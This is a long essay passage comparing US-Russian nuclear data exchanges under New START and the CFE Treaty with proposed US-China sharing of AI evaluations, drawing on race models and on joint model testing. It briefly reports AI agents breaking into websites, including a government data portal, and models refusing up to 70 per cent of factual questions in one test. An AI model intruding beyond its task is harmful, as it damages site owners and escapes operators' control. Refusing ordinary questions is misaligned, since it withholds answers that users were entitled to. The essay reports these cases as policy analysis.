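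The third option was to leave the treaty. On 18 May 2023 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would have required the United States to withdraw from New START and enlarge its arsenal. A government that leaves can build what it likes and no longer has to defend a treaty that its rival ignores, but it also releases the rival from the limits. Sullivan said that an open-ended nuclear competition was in neither country's interest, and that the United States would keep to the limits as long as Russia did.

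Someone who considered inspections vital could still oppose withdrawing from New START after the suspension, because leaving the treaty would not have restored them. Critics nonetheless saw staying as inconsistent. *On Arms Control and Why New START's Suspension Does Not Really Matter* (Dodge, 2023) noted that supporters had once treated inspections as vital and now showed little alarm at losing them. It cited two former State Department officials, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who did not think the suspension threatened America's supreme interests. Dodge is right that some supporters had changed their emphasis.

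Congress made the American countermeasures harder to reverse. According to Russia Matters' *FY24 NDAA*, the 2024 defence act barred the Pentagon from spending money on New START notifications to Russia, with an exception if Russia provided similar information. The draft that TASS quoted required the defence secretary to certify in writing that Russia was providing it before he could waive the ban. An administration that wanted to restart the exchange by notifying Russia first would therefore have faced a legal obstacle.

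### Limits without figures

Both governments said they would keep to New START's limits after they stopped exchanging data, and they apparently did so, or came very close, for most of the next three years. When relations are bad, keeping to a limit is easier than continuing an exchange, because a government can comply without admitting inspectors or telling its rival anything. It can also describe its restraint however it likes. The United States said Russia was still legally bound, while Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, called Russia's compliance "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill", according to the Arms Control Association.

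Each side also had reason to fear the other's response if the limits ended. Both may have been able to double their deployed arsenals, so a government that openly exceeded 1,550 warheads could expect its rival to follow. That threat deterred only increases large enough to notice.

The United States could still detect large changes using satellites and other intelligence. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits that year. The department also judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It could not certify that Russia had complied.

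Russia's last declaration helps to explain why. On 1 September 2022 Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so almost any increase would have been a breach. The United States had room for another 131 in March 2023.

Suppose American analysts started from 1,549 warheads and later saw one Russian submarine enter long-term maintenance while another returned to service, each with 16 missiles. If every missile carried four warheads, the total would not change. If those on the returning submarine carried five, the total would rise by 16 to 1,565, putting Russia 15 over the limit. Satellite images could show both submarines but not the extra warheads. To add 300 warheads, one per missile, Russian crews would have to work on 300 missiles, and American intelligence would be much more likely to notice.

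Under the full treaty, notifications, inspections and Russia's declared warhead total for each missile and submarine base would have narrowed this gap. According to the 2024 report, the risk that inspectors would find a false figure could also deter Russia from declaring one.

A new declaration also stops errors from building up. If analysts could misjudge changes in the Russian total by up to 20 warheads every six months, truthful declarations twice a year would keep the error to 20 or less. After two years without a declaration, it could reach 80. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, had similarly expected each side to become less confident over time that the other was complying with the warhead limit.

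In December 2024 Russia again promised to observe the limits but declined to discuss American doubts or supply information that might have eased them. The State Department did not claim that data and inspections would have settled the matter completely, nor did it find that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

### After New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. His offer would have extended the existing arrangement, in which both sides promised to respect the limits without exchanging the data needed to verify compliance. President Trump did not commit to the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

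The two governments agreed that day to restore a high-level military channel they had suspended in 2021, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. Commanders can use such a channel to ask about a particular movement or incident, but it does not oblige either side to report its forces.

The United States objected to a purely bilateral agreement mainly because it would leave out China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control was no longer possible without China because its stockpile was large and growing fast. China's foreign ministry replied that Chinese forces were not on the same scale as American and Russian forces and that China would not join disarmament talks at this stage. It urged the United States to accept Putin's offer.

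Moscow said that talks wider than a bilateral agreement would have to cover Britain and France. That had become harder because President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would no longer publish the size of its arsenal, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

By the autumn the Kremlin was saying that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, expected them to be long and technical.

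Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not mention exchanging data, restoring notifications or limiting weapons, and they set no timetable. Putin said the declaration contained no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

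Beijing gave one small sign of movement. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. China may have left it out as a deliberate opening or simply because the statement was short. Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building, which suggests that they still held to the condition in private.

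When the three leaders met, Russia's latest declaration of its strategic forces under New START was more than four years old.

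## Judging whether the exchanges reduced the danger

How much the world lost when these exchanges stopped depends on what they had achieved. Supporters claim that the exchanges gave each side information about the other's arsenal, held down the number of weapons and made war less likely. An exchange could provide that information without limiting weapons or making war less likely.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If exchanges improved knowledge, estimates made with the data should be more accurate than estimates made without it. If they restrained arms building, governments should have cut or cancelled programmes after learning that a rival was less heavily armed than they had feared. If exchanges prevented war, some crises should have eased because of a declared figure or a notification, or neighbours should have foreseen some attacks because a report did not arrive.

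### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and used the same type of rocket to launch the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Moscow published no figures, so American intelligence agencies had to forecast the size of this "missile gap" themselves. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which belongs to the 1959 series, and revised the figures in September 1961 in another, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961):

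| Soviet missiles on launchers | 1959 series, majority | 1959 series, Air Force | September 1961, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs, 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 |
| ICBMs, mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 |
| Medium-range missiles, 1961 | 250 | 250 | 250–300 |

The majority's ICBM forecast for 1961 was between about six and 20 times the revised figure.

The analysts had seen few missiles to count, so they estimated how many the Soviet Union would need. They calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers could severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They saw no sign of the crash programme needed to build that many, and they doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for a force that still left them open to retaliation. They therefore predicted a smaller force that could deter an attack or strike first if war seemed imminent. Their analysis was careful but left out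 the main reason the number was low. By 1961 the agencies believed that Soviet leaders had found their first ICBM too cumbersome to deploy widely and had decided to wait for a better one.

The errors varied. The CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) says the estimates of late 1959 were realistic about when the first missiles would become operational. The forecast for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States, was also about right. British analysts used different assumptions and did better on ICBMs but worse on the shorter-range missiles.

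Aerial and satellite photography closed the gap, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*. Even then, the Air Force estimated that the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers, at least twice the majority's figure. The agencies could still disagree because, by September 1961, they had good coverage of only a little over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

A truthful Soviet declaration in 1960 would have corrected the American forecast a year earlier, but Moscow had strong reasons not to make one. Its propaganda was exaggerating its ICBM strength, and an honest figure would have exposed the exaggeration and shown that the force was small and vulnerable. Even if Moscow had made one, the Air Force might not have believed it without inspections. The missile gap is therefore good evidence that estimates can go badly wrong without data, but it is not good evidence that rivals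 will exchange data when the errors are largest.

### What the later data added

By the time the START and CFE exchanges began, satellites had already removed the largest errors in estimates of the other side's forces. Even Kristensen's outside estimate of the Russian warheads that New START would count was fairly close to the first declared figure. The exchanges could improve these estimates, but they could not produce another correction as large as the one in 1961. The clearest public example of an exchange exposing the recipient's errors is the Soviet CFE data of 1990, which led American analysts to cut their first estimate of the missing weapons by more than half.

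For New START, most of the public evidence is testimony by current and former American officials. Vaddi (2019), in *The Importance of the New START Treaty*, told a House committee that notifications and inspections were uniquely useful for learning how many warheads a missile carried and whether a weapon was really out of service. Russia also had to exhibit the Avangard, a new glide vehicle that manoeuvres towards its target after a missile releases it. American inspectors could measure and photograph this weapon, the first of its kind that Russia was known to have fielded.

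Vaddi also quoted two successive commanders of American strategic forces. General John Hyten said that nothing could really replace inspecting a weapon in person. Admiral Charles Richard wrote that without the treaty, intelligence agencies would probably have to change what they collected and invested in. The treaty freed satellites and analysts to watch Iran, North Korea and China, so its end would leave fewer of them for that work even if the United States could still count Russian missiles accurately.

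James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, gave a similar but narrower endorsement during the debate over ratifying New START. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes him as saying that the country was better off with the treaty "from an intelligence perspective only".

These witnesses were well placed to know, but they had a stake in the treaty. General Chilton's command had advised the American negotiators, and Vaddi was arguing for an extension. Most of them were also predicting what would happen without the data, not comparing estimates made before and after it arrived. A better test would be to compare the classified American estimates of January 2011 with the figures Russia declared that March, but no such comparison is public.

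The evidence that exchanges improved knowledge is still strong. The witnesses identified facts that satellites could not supply, and the treaty's procedures were designed to collect them. The improvement was probably greater for European states without their own satellites. It was smaller for the United States, except on warhead numbers.

### Whether better figures held down the number of weapons

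The United States kept building missiles after it learned that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, and by the late 1960s it had 1,054 of its own. It might have built more if it had still believed the older forecast, but the correction did not lead to the modest programme that the theory of worst-case planning predicts. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it, and puts more weight on the impression that Soviet missile and space successes made on officials, legislators and the public. If so, better figures would have removed only part of the pressure to build.

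Chilton (2010), in *Statement of General Kevin P. Chilton*, told the Senate that without New START's verification the United States would have to use worst-case analyses to decide what forces it needed, and that planning would become more complex and expensive. But he also asked Congress to fund new work on missiles, bombers and warheads, including a 13 per cent increase for the agency that maintains the warheads. In his view, reliable data about Russia made American modernisation easier to plan, but the modernisation was still necessary.

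The published New START figures are some evidence of restraint. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and Russia together removed 429 launchers and bombers from the count between February 2011 and March 2019, and reduced their deployed warheads by 511. Russia had 132 fewer deployed missiles and bombers than the United States in 2019 and did not seem to be trying to catch up. It had also cut its non-deployed launchers by 185 since 2013, although it could have kept them in reserve for a rapid expansion.

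Money explains some of this, since the Federation also blames a weak economy and corruption for delays in Russian modernisation. But from 2016 Russia also seems to have put fewer warheads than normal on some of its missiles to get below the limit of 1,550. This is more telling because Russia had the missiles and the warheads, so neither poverty nor a shortage of weapons explains why it held back. It is evidence that the limit restrained Russia. The data helped the United States check the limit, but nothing suggests that Russia removed warheads because American declarations had reassured it.

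The three years after Russia stopped reporting in 2023 are a rough test of what the data itself contributed, because both governments still promised to observe the limits. Gottemoeller (2026), in *Testimony of Rose Gottemoeller*, told the Senate that American satellites and other sensors had confirmed that Russia stayed within the limits. The State Department's report for 2024 was less certain, saying that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit. By either account, Russia did not build up quickly after the United States stopped receiving its data.

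It would be rash to conclude that the data never mattered. Three years is a short time in a missile programme, and both sides could still use the detailed records from the previous twelve years. The cost of its war may also have limited what Russia could spend on missiles.

Some predictions about the effects of losing the data have more public evidence behind them than others. Vaddi expected American uncertainty about Russian forces to grow, and by 2024 the State Department could no longer certify that Russia was within the warhead limit. When Russia withheld its Vienna Document data in 2023, Rosa-Hernández predicted that Western countries would have to spend more on intelligence and that governments would be more likely to misread Russian military activity. Published budgets do not show how much governments spend on watching Russia, and no publicly known crisis since then has started because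 a government lacked a Russian declaration.

The forecasts for the period after the limits expired in February 2026 are harder to judge, because neither government now has to declare a total that would show whether it is adding warheads. Gottemoeller warned that Russia could rapidly load more warheads onto its existing missiles. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News (2026) that each country could add several hundred, though it would take time.

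Outside estimates are a poor substitute for exchanged data. Fox News reported that experts put each country's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,700 when New START ended. This does not prove that both countries broke the treaty's limit of 1,550, because such estimates usually include weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty did not count.

If the United States deploys more warheads, the loss of Russian data may not be the reason. The Cipher Brief's *After New START, America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy* reports that Gottemoeller and Richard both thought the United States needed larger nuclear forces because it faced China as well as Russia. They disagreed about New START at the same Senate hearing. Gottemoeller wanted to keep the treaty's limits for another year, while Richard would not recommend an unconditional extension, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New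 START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era*.

The evidence that verified limits restrained building is therefore moderate, while the evidence that exchanging data did so by itself is weak.

### Five cases of greater openness

Dan Lindley, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote one of the few studies to ask directly whether information promotes peace. Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, traced events in five cases to see whether an international body had made rivals better informed and what happened as a result. One was the Concert of Europe, the meetings at which the great powers handled crises from 1814 into the 1830s. The others were United Nations peacekeeping missions. He rated the evidence for each possible effect, including whether information had reduced unfounded fears:

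| Case | What the rivals or the public learned | What followed | Rating for reducing fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | The powers' demands and alliances | Faster bargaining and more effective threats | Weak |
| Cyprus | What each side was doing along the buffer zone | Suspicion often survived, but some troublemakers backed down | Moderate to weak |
| Golan Heights | Forces near the ceasefire line | Little change, since both sides already knew a lot | Moderate to weak |
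| Namibia | How the UN mission and the election worked | False rumours faded; 96 per cent turnout | Moderate to strong |
| Cambodia | That ballots would be secret | False rumours faded; 90 per cent turnout | Moderate to strong |

The ratings are Lindley's own judgements, and they do not always match what he writes. He says there were no fears to reduce on the Golan Heights, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of moderate to weak.

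His most successful cases look least like a data exchange. Some Cambodian voters feared that the pencils in the polling stations contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices to satellites. UN broadcasts could dispel this fear because few people had any other reliable source of news. In Cyprus, each side was so suspicious that a UN report on whether soldiers were repairing a fortification or improving it might not change anyone's mind.

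In the Concert's first crisis, Russia and Prussia were claiming Poland and Saxony, and on 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance against them. The British foreign secretary told the Tsar about it the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. Better information helped to end the crisis peacefully because it showed Russia the threat it faced, not because it calmed anyone's fears. At other points in the Concert's crises, openness made tensions worse before it helped.

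Lindley also found that withholding information could be useful. When Henry Kissinger mediated between Israel and Syria, he filtered and slowed the information each side received about the other's position, and Lindley thinks this almost certainly helped avoid a deadlock.

He concludes that openness helps within a fairly narrow "Goldilocks zone". The rivals must have some mistaken fears, but not fears so deep that they dismiss new evidence, and they must lack good information of their own. By that standard, openness was unlikely to have a large effect on the United States and the Soviet Union, because each had powerful intelligence services. It may have had a larger effect on a smaller European state that received CFE or Vienna Document data.

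Lindley did not make arms control one of his main cases, partly because he found its effects harder to measure. In a shorter survey of the strategic arms talks, he argues that satellites provided most of the information and that agreements were as much a result of political relations as a cause of them. He thinks the agreements mainly helped by making the future more predictable, and he expects the arms race between the superpowers would have been more intense without them.

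Lindley also looked for threat assessments that had changed because of Open Skies flights, in which states let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. He found only one clear example, between Romania and Hungary. In March 1990, almost 20,000 ethnic Romanians and Hungarians fought in the Transylvanian town of Tirgu Mures. Fourteen months later, the two countries agreed that each could make four flights a year over the other. The Hungarian negotiator described the effect as enormous, though he was praising his own agreement. Lindley suspects that four flights a year provided the appearance of openness as much as new information, but he thinks the appearance helped persuade both publics that peace would hold.

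### Why counting wars does not settle it

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of regular military data exchanges on how often rivals fight. A statistical study could compare many pairs of rivals, some that exchanged data and some that did not, but there have been too few exchanges. The main ones also covered overlapping groups of countries in the same decades, alongside inspections and usually limits on weapons.

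The closest studies deal with agreements that end wars. Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examined how long peace lasted after ceasefires between states since the Second World War. Even after allowing for how decisively the war had ended, how destructive it had been and how strong each side was, she found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, especially those with demilitarised zones, peacekeepers or joint commissions to settle disputes. Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun (2010) studied civil war settlements and found that peace was more likely to last when the terms reduced uncertainty, for example through outside monitoring or a duty to hand over military information. Their result is closer to the claim about data exchanges, but former enemies in a civil war usually have no satellites and have to share one country.

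Even a large sample could mislead, because states choose whether to exchange data. Suppose there are 50 friendly pairs of states, each with a 2 per cent chance of war over some period, and 50 hostile pairs, each with a 20 per cent chance. Exchanging data makes no difference to either risk, but 40 of the friendly pairs do it and only 10 of the hostile ones. The pairs that exchange data will have an average risk of 5.6 per cent, and the others 16.4 per cent. An analyst who ignored the difference between friendly and hostile pairs would conclude that exchanges had cut the danger by about two-thirds.

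### Whether disclosure only follows peace

The strategist Colin Gray turned this problem into a general objection to arms control in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that the hostility that makes an agreement necessary also prevents it. This is a stronger form of Crawford's remark that arms control is easiest when states need it least. Applied to data exchanges, Gray's argument implies that disclosure is a sign of peace rather than a cause of it.

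The origins of the exchanges mostly support him. The CFE Treaty, the Vienna Document and START I came at the end of the Cold War, and New START came during an attempt to repair American relations with Russia. In 2002, when relations were especially good, the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty without any verification provisions. Lindley treats that omission as a symptom of low tension. During the missile gap, when the Americans most needed Soviet figures, they had no chance of getting them.

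Gray's paradox fits less well with what happened once the exchanges had begun. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 but continued to report under New START for almost nine more years. By 2019 the United States and Russia had carried out nearly 300 inspections, according to the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Both met the limits that took effect in 2018. If their disclosures had merely reflected good relations, the disclosures should have stopped much earlier.

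The Standing Consultative Commission set up under SALT also did useful work as relations worsened in the 1970s. By 1978, according to Lindley, it had resolved six of the eight compliance questions the United States had raised. The United States and the Soviet Union then largely kept to the unratified SALT II for several years, even while accusing each other of aggression in Afghanistan and elsewhere.

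A defender of Gray could answer that none of these periods brought the two countries close to war, so the exchanges survived only where they were not badly needed. New START's reporting did end when relations were at their worst. But this defense makes the paradox almost impossible to disprove, because any exchange that survives a bad year then counts as proof that the year was not bad enough. The record supports the narrower conclusion that rivals seldom start exchanging data when relations are poor, but a working exchange can outlast a serious decline.

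Hungary and Romania are a partial exception even to that. They agreed on their flights soon after deadly ethnic violence, while nationalists in both countries were still stirring up hostility. But both governments had already decided they wanted calmer relations, and the flights gave them a way to show it.

### Whether any war did not happen

There is almost no direct evidence that a data exchange prevented a war. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other for four decades before START I, so the continued peace between the United States and Russia afterwards proves little. The nearest thing to a crisis that one of these channels eased was the American alert of 11 September 2001, and no treaty required the message about it.

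States have also gone to war while taking part in the exchanges. Russia fought Georgia in 2008 and attacked Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, when all three countries participated in the Vienna Document. Russia was not acting on a mistaken count of Georgian or Ukrainian tanks, so these wars are evidence only against the claim that disclosure restrains deliberate attack.

The evidence that the exchanges gave warning is slightly better. In the spring of 2021, Russia refused to explain its build-up near Ukraine but let Swiss inspectors visit two regions close to the border, according to Rosa-Hernández. It did not invade that year. In January 2022, before it invaded, it cited the pandemic to reject a Latvian request to inspect its forces. A government comparing the two responses would have had one more reason to worry, but it would also have known that the pandemic had disrupted inspections for almost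 two years.

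## Whether rivals in AI meet the political conditions

Governments and companies already share some AI evaluations, mostly with allies or with competitors subject to the same laws. The United States and China, which lead in AI and distrust each other, have so far agreed only to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

### What developers and allied governments share

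In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. China is not a member. Since then, the members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. The first used Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. In 2025 they tested whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, would leak data, help with fraud or break into computers. The members mainly wanted to learn why their results differed, so they shared little secret information.

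The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports on them.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other was already selling, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and each let the other publish the results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. WIRED reported in the same weeks that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but would keep access open for safety tests. A narrow exchange can apparently continue during a commercial dispute, at least where both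 companies can go to the same courts.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large American developers that has no Chinese members, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's Ministry of Commerce announced that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had held a first AI dialogue during that week's trade talks and would hold the next by the end of November. Bessent and He are powerful sponsors for the dialogue, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it.

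Presidents Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government to AI. Both texts promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish a channel for incidents, but neither requires anyone to share an evaluation. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, said the Chinese statement gave few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notice would contain. New START, by contrast, had 42 formats to settle such questions.

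At a gala in New York on 10 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Phoenix Television's Chinese-language report, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (凤凰网, 2026), described the aim as exchanging norms for testing large models. Under either wording, the two governments would discuss how to test models and could do so without revealing any model's scores.

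Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control". That is less specific than the agreement Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, when both governments said publicly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

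China and the United States set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a result.

### Methods, results and incidents

These arrangements involve three different kinds of information, and a government could sensibly agree to share one while refusing another:

| | What changes hands | Existing example | What a rival could gain |
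|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | How to build and run a test | The institutes' joint exercises | Better tests, and perhaps ways of drawing more out of its own models |
| **Results** | How a named model performed | The OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Knowledge of the model's strengths and weaknesses |
| **Incidents** | What an AI system did, and whether anyone intended it | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement; the planned US–China channel | Knowledge of a weakness that nobody has yet repaired |

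Of the three, evaluation results are the most like the holdings declared under arms treaties, because they describe what a rival has. Incident reports are more like the message Washington sent Moscow on 11 September 2001 to explain its military alert. Evaluation methods have no exact counterpart, though negotiators did similar work when they agreed on what counted as a tank. The conditions under which sharing has a calming effect matter most for results.

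### No ceiling to compare a score with

Under New START, the United States could compare each Russian total with an agreed limit. If China told the United States that one of its models had completed 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, American officials could not make a similar comparison, because no agreement sets a maximum score. No agreement specifies what a developer must do if its model scores too high, either.

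The two governments are not close to such a limit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. The understanding on military decisions sets a limit of sorts, but evaluation results could not show whether either government was keeping to it, because a test can measure how well a model picks targets without revealing whether an officer has to approve the strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

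A limit could also set duties for developers instead of capping capability. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, describes a Chinese framework that offers one example, in which the developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia sort models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model in full. They release a yellow model in stages or limit access to approved researchers and paying users, and they hold back a red one until it has been reviewed. If both governments adopted the same zones, a model's evaluation result would determine its developer's duties, and a false result could conceal a breach.

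Until something like this exists, shared results would resemble the Vienna Document's reports on forces that nobody has capped.

### Balance in a race

Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind the United States in the most advanced AI models, and Bessent put it "many years behind" in chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026), and Alibaba and DeepSeek are turning to Chinese chips.

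The two countries might therefore count as roughly balanced in models but not in the means of making them. Nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made a balance possible without equal numbers, but AI has no accepted equivalent. The American government also does not want balance. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chan thought that confidence in this lead gave Trump more room to approve the talks, which suggests that news of a Chinese breakthrough could make them harder to sustain.

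Near-equality makes a nuclear rivalry more stable, but formal models of technology races suggest it may be the most dangerous state for rivals who are trying to finish first.

### A model in which knowledge makes rivals careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster, so care of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

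A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins. When e is 1, it regards losing as no better than a disaster.

If two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by d, the leader's level of care, s, determines whether the follower tries to overtake. The follower can overtake only if its own level of care is below s − d, so overtaking is worth at most s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The follower holds back only if s(1 − e) is at least s − d, so s can be no greater than d/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader's level of care can be no higher than 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution.

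The result changes when the teams know less. With two teams whose skill is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, the model gives these average chances of disaster:

| Range of skill, and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

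Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row, and the paper concludes more generally that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. But developers test their own models, so they are not completely ignorant whether or not governments share results. A government deciding whether to share is therefore choosing between the last two columns. Sharing raises the risk in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it in the third, where losing matters less to the teams.

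*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that disclosing capabilities has mixed effects. In its model, luck affects who wins, so a small lead may improve a state's chance of winning by a lot or only a little. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters a lot. Rivals have less reason to cut corners if they learn that they are far apart, and more if they learn that they are close. Whether disclosure helps on average depends partly on how much a small lead matters.

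### Why the arms-control argument does not carry over

The arms-control argument works best for planners who already assume the worst. Teams in the race models instead weigh all the possibilities, so what they learn can alarm them. Learning that China is just behind will change little for American developers who already assume so, but developers who had assumed a comfortable lead may shorten their safety tests.

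The two arguments also concern different dangers. In the arms argument, the dangers are large forces and a war started by misjudgement. In the race models, the danger is a disaster caused by the winner's haste, which the rivals would face even if neither considered attacking.

The race models assume a single prize that the loser can never win back, which may exaggerate the danger. If AI improves step by step and the lead changes hands, a developer that spends an extra month on testing can catch up later, as a state that paused a missile programme could resume it. But a developer that expects the next model to build its own successor may think a month could decide the race.

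The models also concern disclosures of skill, whereas evaluations can measure care as well. Testing whether an AI model obeys instructions to attack a power station, or whether its safeguards withstand a determined user, partly shows how careful its developer has been. Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses how careful to be without seeing the other's choice. Rivals who could see each other's level of care could make their own depend on it, as in the unsigned pause in nuclear testing around 1960. This is a reason to share results on safeguards before results on capability, though attackers may also learn from the safeguard results which safeguards are weak.

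### Governments that do not own the models

Russia declared missiles that its own armed forces held, whereas Bessent and He Lifeng would be speaking about models that private companies own and have tested themselves.

According to Lee and Hedlin, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. Some states have acted on their own. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. California officials could therefore learn of an incident before the federal officials who are supposed to explain it to the Chinese government.

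Six large American technology companies signed a White House accord in September. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord does not require the companies to report anything to a regulator. The federal government could run more tests of its own, but its testing centre, CAISSI, has a budget of $15 million a year. Britain's institute has almost $90 million, although British developers released one notable model in 2025 and American developers released 59.

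China's government has more power over its companies and has recently required safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But it has no single body like CAISSI. Several ministries and agencies share the work, and some lack the technical staff to do it. Lee and Hedlin write that many of the best-qualified people work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models.

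The problem is most obvious in an emergency. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that an intrusion by agents into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Washington could use the new channel to give that assurance only if the company running the agents had first told it what they were doing.

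Companies now voluntarily let government institutes test many of their models. If a duty to report led them to expect officials to pass the results to China, they might share less at home. A law could compel them to hand over results, but it could not easily make them look hard for dangers they would rather not find.

### What the other side could do with the answers

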